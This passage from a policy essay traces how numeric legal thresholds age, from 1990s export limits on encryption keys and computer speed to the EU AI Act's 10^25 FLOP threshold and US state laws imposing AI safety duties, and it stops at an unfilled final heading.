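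The third attack, DROWN, followed in March 2016 and exploited SSLv2, a version of the protocol released in 1995 and replaced within a year. Its export mode encrypted with a full-length key but sent all except 40 bits of that key unencrypted. Adrian's *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* explains that an attacker could use a server's SSLv2 mode to decrypt modern connections that relied on the same RSA key, even if those connections were to a different machine. About 10 per cent of trusted web servers still supported SSLv2, but 22 per cent were vulnerable, many because they shared a key with an old mail server. By late March 2016 the vulnerable share had fallen only to 16 per cent. Support for export RSA had dropped to 1.8 per cent of trusted servers by then, a year after FREAK.

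Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted its limits before engineers drafted the protocol. This is fair but incomplete, since programmers also wrote the bug and administrators left the weak modes on for fifteen years after the legal reason for them had ended. The exposure limits in American factories stayed in force because the regulator could not change the text. Officials changed the encryption rules fairly quickly, but a repeal does not change products already built to comply with the old rule, and nobody had a duty to remove the weak modes from existing software.

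### The 56-bit line in today's regulations

The old numbers are still in the export regulations. According to *Key Length*, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (the renamed export bureau), the main encryption entry on the control list covers symmetric keys of more than 56 bits, RSA and ordinary Diffie-Hellman keys of more than 512 bits, and elliptic-curve keys (a more compact kind of public key) of more than 112 bits. These thresholds separated weak products from strong ones in the 1990s, but virtually every product that encrypts data now uses at least 128 bits, so they now separate products with serious encryption from products without any.

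Officials have updated the exceptions instead. The 2000 rule allowed most products to be exported at any key length under License Exception ENC. The Federal Register's *Encryption Simplification* (2008) raised some of that exception's limits to reflect advances in technology. In 2010 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped a 30-day wait for less sensitive products, whose makers could register, export immediately and file a yearly report. This arrangement works tolerably well, and its main drawback is paperwork. It also makes the law hard to read, because the control list contains a strict limit, and readers have to know about the exceptions to learn that it restricts hardly anyone.

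Exceptions can also outlive their purpose. The exception for key recovery dates from 1996. Officials removed its central requirements in 1998 because the promised infrastructure had not appeared, but they kept the exception itself until 2008, when they deleted it as "obsolete".

The main numbers have stayed the same partly because the United States does not set them alone. They come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on common lists of arms and sensitive technologies to control. Members revise the lists every year, but only by consensus, and each then has to change its own law. Hong Kong follows the lists even though it is not a member, and the control list of its Trade and Industry Department, as amended in 2025, also sets the threshold at 56 bits.

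In 2018 the members agreed to add post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand attack by quantum computers, to the control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2019) noted that the types of algorithm on the list had not changed since 1998, and that companies were already selling post-quantum products that it did not cover. The old text had also applied to anything "equivalent" to a 56-bit key. Since experts had not settled how to compare the new methods with the old, the bureau removed the word and described the new algorithms by the mathematical problems they are based on. The key-length measure had been precise for 20 years but could not be applied to the most important new products. The bureau's guidance page still quotes the wording that this rule replaced.

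### Ceilings, floors and a definition that caught defenders

The encryption limits set a maximum strength to keep foreign users' protection weak, and much of the harm followed from that purpose, whatever the number. Most AI safety requirements would set a minimum, which companies could exceed. If the 1996 law had required at least 40 bits, Netscape could have shipped 128-bit keys to everyone, and there would have been no export mode for attackers to revive. A minimum can still become outdated and give false comfort to people who meet it, but FREAK is weak evidence that minimum safety requirements would backfire. It is better evidence that a number built into shared software can stay there after the law changes.

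A later entry on the Wassenaar list is a closer comparison to safety requirements, because it was meant to protect people. Companies in Europe had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists. In December 2013 the members agreed to control the trade in tools for "intrusion software". They defined this as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, and that also takes data, alters data, or makes a program run instructions from outside.

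Spyware does all of this, but so does an ordinary exploit, the code a security researcher writes to prove that a flaw is real. The control covered the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technical knowledge for developing it, but not the software itself. A researcher who sent details of a flaw to a software maker in another country could therefore be exporting controlled technology, as could a company that tested its foreign offices' defences. The control affected defenders because its drafters had described a technique that both attackers and defenders use.

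When the US Commerce Department proposed to adopt the control in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. It withdrew the proposal and renegotiated with the other members. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response, and to narrow the part on operating tools to command and control software. The United States put its version into effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the first agreement. European Union members had made the original text binding at the end of 2014.

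The comment procedure worked here because people whom the definition wrongly covered could object before it bound them in the United States. The encryption rules of 1996, 1998 and 2000, by contrast, took effect immediately, with comments invited afterwards, because the government treated them as matters of foreign affairs. Better wording would have helped with intrusion software, though it could not have helped with 40-bit keys. The drafters could have written an exemption for disclosing flaws without any new science, by consulting people who disclose them professionally.

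### Replacing an algorithm without changing the law

Federal agencies must also encrypt their own data, but US law regulates this differently. The federal information security statute requires the Secretary of Commerce to make standards compulsory for civilian agencies, based on work by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency in the same department as the export bureau. The statute itself specifies no algorithm or key length. Many private companies also follow NIST's choices, partly because they want to sell to the government.

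NIST was able to replace DES, which had been a federal standard since 1977, without a vote in Congress. Blaze and colleagues recalled that many experts had expected from the start that its 56-bit key would become highly vulnerable before the end of the century. In 1997, a year before EFF's machine, NIST opened a public competition for a successor. Cryptographers around the world submitted 15 designs that met the entry requirements and spent two years trying to break one another's. NIST chose a Belgian design in October 2000 and published it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001, with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. It withdrew DES in May 2005.

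Replacing DES was slow. It remained an official standard for almost seven years after a small charity broke it in public. Triple DES, a stopgap that runs DES three times, stayed acceptable for protecting new data until the end of 2023. Delegation also depends on the integrity of the body that receives it. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. Researchers showed the next year that whoever had chosen its constants might be able to predict its output. NIST did not advise against using it until September 2013, after press reports based on leaked NSA documents. The public competition for AES had made that kind of problem much less likely, because nobody had to trust a single author.

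NIST is now replacing public-key encryption in the same way. A large quantum computer could break RSA and Diffie-Hellman, and an attacker can record traffic today to decrypt it later, so the replacement must be in use before such a computer exists. NIST asked for candidates in 2016. Attacks eliminated several during the process, including SIKE, which two researchers broke in 2022 in about an hour on a single processor core. In August 2024 NIST published three standards. ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, both rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA, a slower signature method, relies on a different kind of mathematics. A 2022 statute requires agencies to plan the move to post-quantum encryption, which it defines by resistance to attack, leaving the choice of algorithms to NIST.

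ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use structured lattices, which have extra regularity that makes the methods faster but that an attacker might be able to exploit. If a team published a new attack on structured lattices, NIST's cryptographers could work out whether it worked against either standard and, if it did, begin withdrawing that standard without waiting for Congress.

NIST might be slow to react, as it was with DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. But a legislature that had written ML-KEM into law would first have to consult similar experts and then need months to amend the statute.

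NIST has also prepared for a failure of this kind. SLH-DSA is ready for signatures, and in March 2025 NIST selected HQC, which does not depend on lattices, as a backup for key agreement. Withdrawing a standard would be easier than removing it from use. By then, browsers, phones and servers around the world would support ML-KEM and negotiate which method to use, and administrators would have to switch ML-KEM off. Many administrators had not switched off export keys after fifteen years.

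## Why do legal thresholds on computing power age so fast?

Legal limits on computer speed and on encryption keys both age because computing power keeps getting cheaper, but the effect is more direct for computer speed because the law limits computing power itself. Between 1993 and January 2002, the US government revised its export limit for fast computers seven times. The EU now uses a similar threshold to identify the AI models that need the strictest oversight, and governments and companies were already pressing the European Commission to change it in 2025. In both cases, engineers also learned to get high performance from machines or models below the limit, which regulators can't fix by changing the number.

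### A thousandfold rise in under a decade

Weapons designers use fast computers to simulate nuclear explosions, and weather forecasters use the same machines. The US government wanted its manufacturers to sell to the forecasters but not to weapons laboratories in certain countries, so it required export licences for computers above a set speed. It measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The speed was "theoretical" because it was calculated from the machine's design, such as how fast its processors ran, rather than measured on a real task.

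The Commerce Department set the limit at 195 MTOPS in 1992 and raised it to 1,500 in 1994 (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in the third, where the limit was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian buyers. The civilian limit, which also applied to military buyers from August 2000, then rose as follows:

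| Date of rule or announcement | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Congress added a separate limit in the defence authorisation act for 1998, which required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If the Secretary of Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The President could raise this threshold, but first had to report to Congress on whether foreign firms sold comparable machines, what military uses such machines had and how those uses would affect national security. The new threshold took effect six months after the report.

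Notice levels became outdated in the roughly six months they took to come into force. President Clinton announced a level of 6,500 MTOPS in July 1999, and it took effect in February 2000. That same month he announced a rise to 12,500, which took effect on 14 August. On 30 August he announced a rise to 28,000. He had announced a replacement for each of the first two levels within about two weeks of its taking effect. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least three times the reporting threshold Congress had set seven years earlier.

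GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) calculated that the licence limit had risen nearly a thousandfold since 1993. Better chips explain only part of this. If computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months, as the cryptographers who studied key lengths in 1996 assumed, it would have grown about fortyfold in eight years. Much of the remaining rise probably came from a decision to sell more freely after the Cold War.

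Officials mostly justified the increases by pointing to the computers already on the market. GAO objected that they had barely examined what a foreign military could do with machines between the old and new limits, although the 1998 act required it. The objection is a good one. Engineers had designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter aircraft, on a 958-MTOPS supercomputer, and a machine of that speed was just as useful for designing aircraft after faster ones went on sale.

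Even the claims about the market could be wrong. The report to Congress justifying the 2002 increase predicted that servers running at about 190,000 MTOPS would be widely available early that year, and named ten manufacturers. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. Officials had relied on what industry representatives told them. The government may have raised the limit too soon this time, after years in which it had been too low.

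### What happened when buyers linked small machines

By 2000, the unit used to measure computing power, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), had become a bigger problem than the level of the threshold. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that engineers had linked ordinary, uncontrolled computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit was 28,000. A buyer in China or India could order the parts separately without a licence. Government experts and industry representatives agreed that MTOPS had become an outdated and invalid way to decide which machines needed a licence. It was a poor measure of new processor designs, and it did not account for how quickly a computer fetched data from memory or how well its parts were connected.

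A technical committee advising the Commerce Department looked at three other measures. GAO found that none would solve the clustering problem, because they also rated one machine at a time. Another option was to control the network equipment that joined the machines, but buyers could get most of it cheaply from other countries.

People disagreed about how far clusters undermined the controls. Experts at Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, said that clusters were easier to build than to operate. In October 2001 the Defense Department concluded that a cluster did not match a single powerful machine, but the State Department thought that clustering had made control impossible. GAO warned in 2002 that the new limit would let countries buy computers they had struggled to build for themselves. A cluster's performance depends on the task, which helps reconcile these views. Clusters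 do well on problems that split into independent parts, and badly when thousands of processors must keep exchanging results. Officials could therefore still learn something from MTOPS about some military uses, but very little about others.

In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending the controls because there was no meaningful measure to base them on, but that the 1998 act obliged him to keep them. The House of Representatives rejected a repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207. Supporters of MTOPS argued that it gave exporters and officials a common scale, and that an imperfect measure was better than none.

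In December 2005, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on a replacement, adjusted peak performance, which counts a computer's additions and multiplications of 64-bit numbers in weighted trillions per second. It suited modern processors better but still measured speed. McLoughlin and Fergusson noted in January 2006 that the United States had not yet added it to its regulations and might need approval from Congress, because the 1998 act set the reporting duty in MTOPS. The act allowed the President to change the number, but not the unit.

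### The AI thresholds and their legal status

The AI thresholds count the total number of operations used to train a model, in FLOP, where MTOPS counted operations per second. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 110 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text comes out almost exactly at the EU's threshold:

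6 × 110 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 10^25 FLOP

A developer can do this calculation before training starts, which is a large part of the measure's appeal.

The AI Act's legal test is capability, and its computing threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets that test. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, an official online text of the Act as amended, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools and benchmarks. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. While the tests of capability remain unsettled, the threshold probably determines the outcome in most cases.

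Providers of these models must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, require safety measures, order a provider to withdraw the model and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

American rules have used a figure ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the outgoing Biden administration issued that same month, used 10^26 to define the "controlled models" it restricted. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework. But California used the same threshold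 to define a frontier model in its law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025.

### How many models will be above the line?

Only four known models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of December 2023, the month EU negotiators agreed on the Act. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how that number would grow. They assumed that the world's total computation for AI would multiply by about 4.1 every year, a weighted average of estimates of 3.4 and 6.3. They assigned 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent after that. Then they divided the training share among models by size, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models in each tenfold size band together received roughly ten times as much computation as those in the band below.

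The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year across 1,000 runs of the calculation with varying assumptions. The brackets show the range that contained 90 per cent of the runs.

| End of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

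Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, counted about 30 models above 10^25 in April 2025 and two above 10^26. Six had appeared in the previous two months. At three a month, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of that year, above the median forecast of 45 but within the forecast range. We can't use this count to test the forecasts for later years, but it is no reason to think they are too high.

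Kumar and Manning also tested their method on past years, and their predicted ranges contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023. But they had fitted the method to data from those same years, which weakens this evidence. Their database includes only notable models, so their counts probably miss some models. However, not every model in the forecast falls under the Act. Some Chinese models may never reach the European market, and it is unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose.

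The forecast's median is 77 models above 10^25 at the end of 2026 and 81 above 10^26 at the end of 2028. If the Commission multiplied its threshold by ten, it would therefore gain about two years before about as many models exceeded the new one.

### A small model with more computation in use

Extra computation improves a model's answers after training as well as during it. A developer or user can have the model work through a longer chain of reasoning on each task, or generate many answers and keep the best. Researchers call the computation used this way inference compute. None of the thresholds include it, because they cover only computation used up to the end of training.

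Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, shows how much this could matter. Earlier research suggested that using ten times as much computation on a task often improves performance as much as multiplying the original training by somewhere between three and ten. In powers of ten, that makes each step of inference worth 0.5 to 1 steps of training, and Ord takes 0.7 as a rule of thumb. His example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, that receives 10,000 times the usual computation in use. Since 10,000 is four powers of ten, the model's effective training is:

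24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8

It would perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the EU threshold. With the lowest estimate of 0.5, the equivalent would be 10^26 FLOP, still ten times the threshold.

This is an illustration, not a measurement. Many methods of using extra computation stop helping after a while, and Ord accepts that a 2023 model given 100,000 times the computation might waste most of it. The gains are also largest in mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the answer, and smaller for tasks that call for quick judgement. But developers were already improving these methods fast when he wrote. OpenAI had shown that its o3 model was still gaining on a set of abstract puzzles while using 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. And a person who wants help with one dangerous project could pay for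 heavy computation on only a handful of questions.

With both AI models and computer clusters, the regulator rates a product as it leaves the maker, and the user later gets more out of it by combining many small runs or many small machines. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews three more ways to build a strong model while staying under a training threshold: adapting a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, and expanding a small model into a larger one. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation.

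Counting the computation used to run a model as well would be hard to put into practice. A developer knows how much computation it used in training, but it can't know how much a customer will use next year, and it can't find out once it has published a model for anyone to download. The same model could also be above the threshold in one office and below it in another, depending on how people use it. Ord suggests a possible fix, which is to cover models above 10^26 FLOP, plus models above about 10^24 that have had extra training to make use of long reasoning. He concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. It would also be much broader, since 19 known models were above 10^24 in 2023, compared with four above 10^25, and developers now routinely train their models to reason at length.

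### Is the number out of date, or the measure?

A legal threshold on training compute can become outdated because the number is too low or because compute no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. If all the dangerous models ranked at the top by compute and the threshold was some way below them, a regulator could raise it to exempt more harmless models without exempting any dangerous ones. If dangerous and harmless models were mixed together in the ranking, any threshold would misclassify some of them, and moving it would only exchange one kind of mistake for the other.

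Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models had probably passed the threshold, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that a model could approach the best with less computation. The number of models above the threshold is a reason to raise it, while DeepSeek's efficiency is a reason to lower it. Regnier concluded that the threshold should change over time and that capability benchmarks should supplement it, though only the benchmarks would address a model like DeepSeek's.

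A growing count of models above the threshold does not prove that the threshold is out of date either. If the four models of 2023 were dangerous enough to need oversight, then 77 models with the same abilities need it too, however ordinary they have become. Evidence that models just above 10^25 are safe could justify a higher threshold, and regulators have more of that evidence than they did, since people have now used models of roughly that size for over three years. A regulator may also have to raise the threshold because it lacks the staff to supervise everybody. That is a legitimate reason, but it concerns the regulator's capacity rather than the models, and it repeats the practice that GAO criticised in the 1990s, when officials moved the limit to follow the market.

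### Keeping the count as a first filter

Despite these faults, there is a good case for continuing to count training operations. More computation still tends to produce a more capable model, the total is easier to determine than any other input, and the developer knows it early enough to prepare. A threshold also spares the great majority of developers from having to prove anything. Ansari thinks the computation models use when they run has made the thresholds inadequate on their own, but would still keep them to find models that deserve a closer look. But Wouter Seinen, a partner at Pinsent Masons, considers the count a flawed measure and says it is unclear how the Commission would audit it.

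A compute threshold can tolerate mistakes if a better assessment follows it. When passing the threshold means only that a developer must report the model and run some tests, wrongly including a harmless model adds little burden, and the number can stay low. The AI Act attaches most of its serious duties to the presumption that crossing the threshold triggers, so a wrong inclusion is more burdensome and companies have more reason to fight the number. The Act relies on the Commission to individually designate models that the threshold wrongly leaves out. The EU AI Act's *Recital 111* describes this power as a complement to the threshold. It could work well for a model like DeepSeek's if the Commission has enough people to notice such models, but LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) doubted that it does.

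A relative threshold could replace the fixed number or supplement it. It would cover any model trained with, for example, at least a tenth of the computation of the largest model so far, and the regulator could update the reference point every three months. Kumar and Manning forecast that this would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, while the fixed 10^25 threshold would cover about 48 new ones in 2028. A steady number is convenient for a regulator with a fixed budget. But a model would stop being covered as soon as somebody trained a much larger one, even though it would be as capable as before. Relative thresholds therefore make most sense if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else's defences, and much less if it comes from a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to make a pathogen. Developers would also need to know the size of their rivals'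 largest models, which companies often keep secret.

Another approach is to regulate the company instead of the model. California's law combines the two, reserving its heaviest duties for developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue and research spending are easy to audit, and a dollar threshold goes out of date slowly because inflation and business growth are slow compared with growth in computing. Once a company is covered, it also matters less whether it improved its models through training or through longer reasoning. But a small company can now produce a strong model by building on other people's work, and a revenue test would not cover it. Regulating companies works best when the main worry is what the few largest laboratories do, including with models they have not released.

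Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers want to regulate. A good test should show that a model performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, whatever method the developer used. But a low score can also mean that the testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities, and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Requiring developers to test every model to find out whether the rules apply would also mean testing thousands of harmless models. Regulators need an inexpensive way to decide who must test, and training compute is currently the most practical candidate, though better tests could change that within a few years.

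### Has the Commission changed the number?

The threshold is one of the few parts of the Act that the European Commission can amend itself, through a delegated act. Article 51 requires it to do so when technical progress makes a change necessary, and also lets it add benchmarks and indicators. This gives it more flexibility than the President had under the 1998 act, in which the unit was fixed.

Pressure to change the threshold has come mostly from those who want it raised. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, written for the regulatory news service MLex, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for providers to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states on the subject in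 September 2025.

An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note listed the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside, even though they guide the designation of models that the threshold misses. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that in April the Commission had still not committed to an update, despite requests from experts and governments.

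Legislators then amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus but did not change the threshold. It was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. No later change was known as of early December 2026.

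## What does it cost to leave a safety duty vague?

A developer can calculate whether its next model will cross the EU's 10^25 threshold, even if that threshold ages badly, but it can't calculate whether it has taken "reasonable care". Lawmakers choose such vague wording to avoid fixing a bad measure in law, but someone still has to decide what it requires, which can cost money and sometimes reduce safety.

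### Paying once or paying every time

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of precise rules and open-ended duties, or "standards". A precise rule usually costs more to create, because lawmakers have to research the right answer in advance. An open-ended duty costs more each time somebody uses it, because firms need advice on what it requires and judges have to decide what it required after the conduct has taken place. People are also more likely to comply with the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

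Suppose a precise rule on testing AI models costs 100 units more to write than a duty of reasonable care, and saves 2 units each time a firm or court applies it. The rule pays for itself after 50 cases:

100 ÷ 2 = 50

If researchers discover after 20 cases that the required test doesn't work, the rule has saved only 40 units, and the open-ended duty would have been 60 units cheaper. Writing a new rule at full price every 20 cases would lose another 60 units each time. But if an agency can revise the rule for 30 units, each revision saves 10 units more than it costs. The rule then breaks even after 140 cases, by which time lawmakers have paid for the original and six revisions:

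100 + (6 × 30) = 280 = 140 × 2

So a precise rule can make sense even in a fast-moving field if revising it is cheap enough.

The number of times a rule will be applied also matters. Drivers apply a speed limit millions of times a day, which justifies a lot of work on getting it right. Only a few companies train the largest AI models, and Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply that about 17 models would pass 10^26 operations during 2026. Each release involves many decisions about testing and safeguards, but the total number of decisions is still small, which favours the open-ended duty.

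Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, had already connected detail with obsolescence. As Fon and Parisi (2004), in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, summarise the argument, unforeseen changes affect detailed rules more, so lawmakers have to revise them more often. Fon and Parisi combined this with Kaplow's point about frequency. In their model, lawmakers choose the level of detail that makes the following as large as possible:

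(N × V) − F − (N × C)

N is the number of times people apply the law, V is its value each time, F is the cost of writing it and C is the cost of deciding a case. More detail raises V and F and lowers C, so it is worth more when the law is applied often. Rapid change lowers V and makes extra detail less valuable. When frequency of use and the pace of change both increase, as they may in AI, the model doesn't show in general whether more detail is better. Fon and Parisi found that European civil codes fit the model's predictions well, but those codes deal with subjects such as property and inheritance, which change much more slowly than AI.

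### How firms respond when they don't know the rule

This arithmetic covers mainly the legal and court costs of an unclear duty. The duty may do more harm by affecting what firms do about safety while they wait to learn what it requires. A developer has to decide how many testers to hire and which safeguards to build before it releases a model, but a court may take years to rule on whether it did enough.

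*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, showed that uncertainty about a legal standard can lead a firm to take either less care or more. A careless firm may escape liability, which weakens its reason to be careful. But each extra precaution also improves its chance of paying nothing, which can lead it to take more care than is worthwhile.

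The table gives invented figures for two developers, each deciding whether to spend 10 units on extra testing. A court that finds a developer careless makes it pay for all the harm.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm without the extra testing | 60 | 60 |
| Expected harm with it | 52 | 40 |
| Chance of liability without the extra testing | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of liability with it | 20% | 18% |
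| Expected damages saved by testing | 30 − 10.4 = 19.6 | 12 − 7.2 = 4.8 |

Developer A expects a court to give it credit for testing, so testing cuts its expected damages by 19.6 units. It does the testing, even though this prevents only 8 units of harm, less than the testing costs. Developer B doesn't expect that credit, so testing would cut its expected damages by only 4.8 units. It skips the testing, although testing would have prevented 20 units of harm.

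In the general version, a firm takes too much care when

F′ × L > (1 − F) × L′

Here L is the expected harm and F is the chance of liability, both at the level of risk that would be best for society. L′ and F′ are how fast they rise as the firm takes more risk. The result also depends on how courts calculate damages. If a careless firm pays only for the harm beyond what a careful firm would have caused, firms no longer have an incentive to overspend on safety, but they still have one to underspend. For catastrophic AI risks, the incentive to underspend is probably stronger anyway, since a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

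Baker and Raskolnikov say in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that sophisticated corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague duties and will accept less favourable rules if they are clear. According to a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), more uncertainty hurts firms when enforcers are more likely to pursue larger departures from the law. So a company that asks for a precise rule isn't necessarily asking for a weak one, though a regulator should still check.

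### "Reasonable care" in California's vetoed bill

California nearly adopted an open-ended duty for advanced AI in 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

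The drafters had trouble with the wording. One version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, as the bill was called, replaced a test of whether a developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability with one of "reasonable assurance". The final text settled on reasonable care and listed four considerations for judging it:

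- the quality of the developer's safety protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks

None of these was conclusive. The comparison with other developers would have given companies a large influence over the legal standard, because what counted as reasonable would have depended partly on what their competitors did. That could raise safety if one company improved its practice and others had to catch up, but it could also protect companies if the entire industry tested too little.

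Other parts of the bill were more specific. It required each developer to write its protocol in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it, and to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. A first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the fine would be at most $10 million. That is small compared with the harms the bill addressed, though the state's Attorney General could also seek damages.

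Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 for reasons other than vagueness. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted a law that could adapt to "a technology still in its infancy". The bill partly provided for this by requiring a state agency to update the computing threshold every year from 2027. But the agency could not have lowered the $100 million cost condition, which changed only with inflation, so it could not have extended the law to cheap but dangerous models.

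A more precise bill might not have been possible. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, criticise the bill for requiring developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause critical harm. They argue that harm depends on how people adapt and use a model, so testing the model alone can't capture it. Replacing "reasonable care" with a named test would not have solved this problem, because no reliable test existed.

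The veto left developers with a duty even less specific than the one in the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* analysis noted that the state's Civil Code already holds people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. That duty has no list of considerations for AI, and it usually matters only after somebody has been harmed.

### Colorado's duty that never took effect

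Colorado's AI act, signed in May 2024, required developers and users of AI systems for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed the compliance date from February 2026 to the end of June. In April 2026 the AI company xAI challenged the act in court. On 14 May the state repealed and replaced it, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), so companies had spent two years preparing for a duty that never applied.

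The new act, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as shifting attention from the technology to its real-world outcomes, as Wang and Barocas recommend. The act still needs detailed rules, and the state's Attorney General scheduled a hearing on the proposed ones for 26 October, less than ten weeks before the start date. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended because of the xAI lawsuit.

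This is good evidence that firms can't plan when a law's content is unsettled, but weaker evidence against the words "reasonable care". Companies also objected to the cost of the original act, and much of the uncertainty came from legislators changing the dates.

### Making developers keep their own promises

California's second attempt, SB 53, took a different approach. Signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, it requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. *California SB 53* (2025) states in its opening findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it does not impose a general duty of care.

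The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to publish a safety protocol and take "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage (Salib, 2025, *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law. AI Law Tracker, a compliance website, gives the New York act's starting date as 1 January 2027. In July 2026 Illinois enacted a law modelled on the other two (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

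A duty to publish and follow a framework is easier to enforce than a duty of care, because an investigator can compare what the company promised with what it did, without deciding what a reasonable company would have done. But the company chooses what to promise. It can break the law by skipping a specific test it committed to, but it runs little legal risk if it only promised to "consider appropriate testing." California requires developers to publish and justify significant changes to their frameworks, which lets critics see when a company weakens its commitments but doesn't stop it from doing so.

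The penalties are also modest. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. The framework duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so one fine is at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Publicity may matter more than the fines, at least for companies that depend on their reputation with business customers.

### Do process duties change practice or only paperwork?

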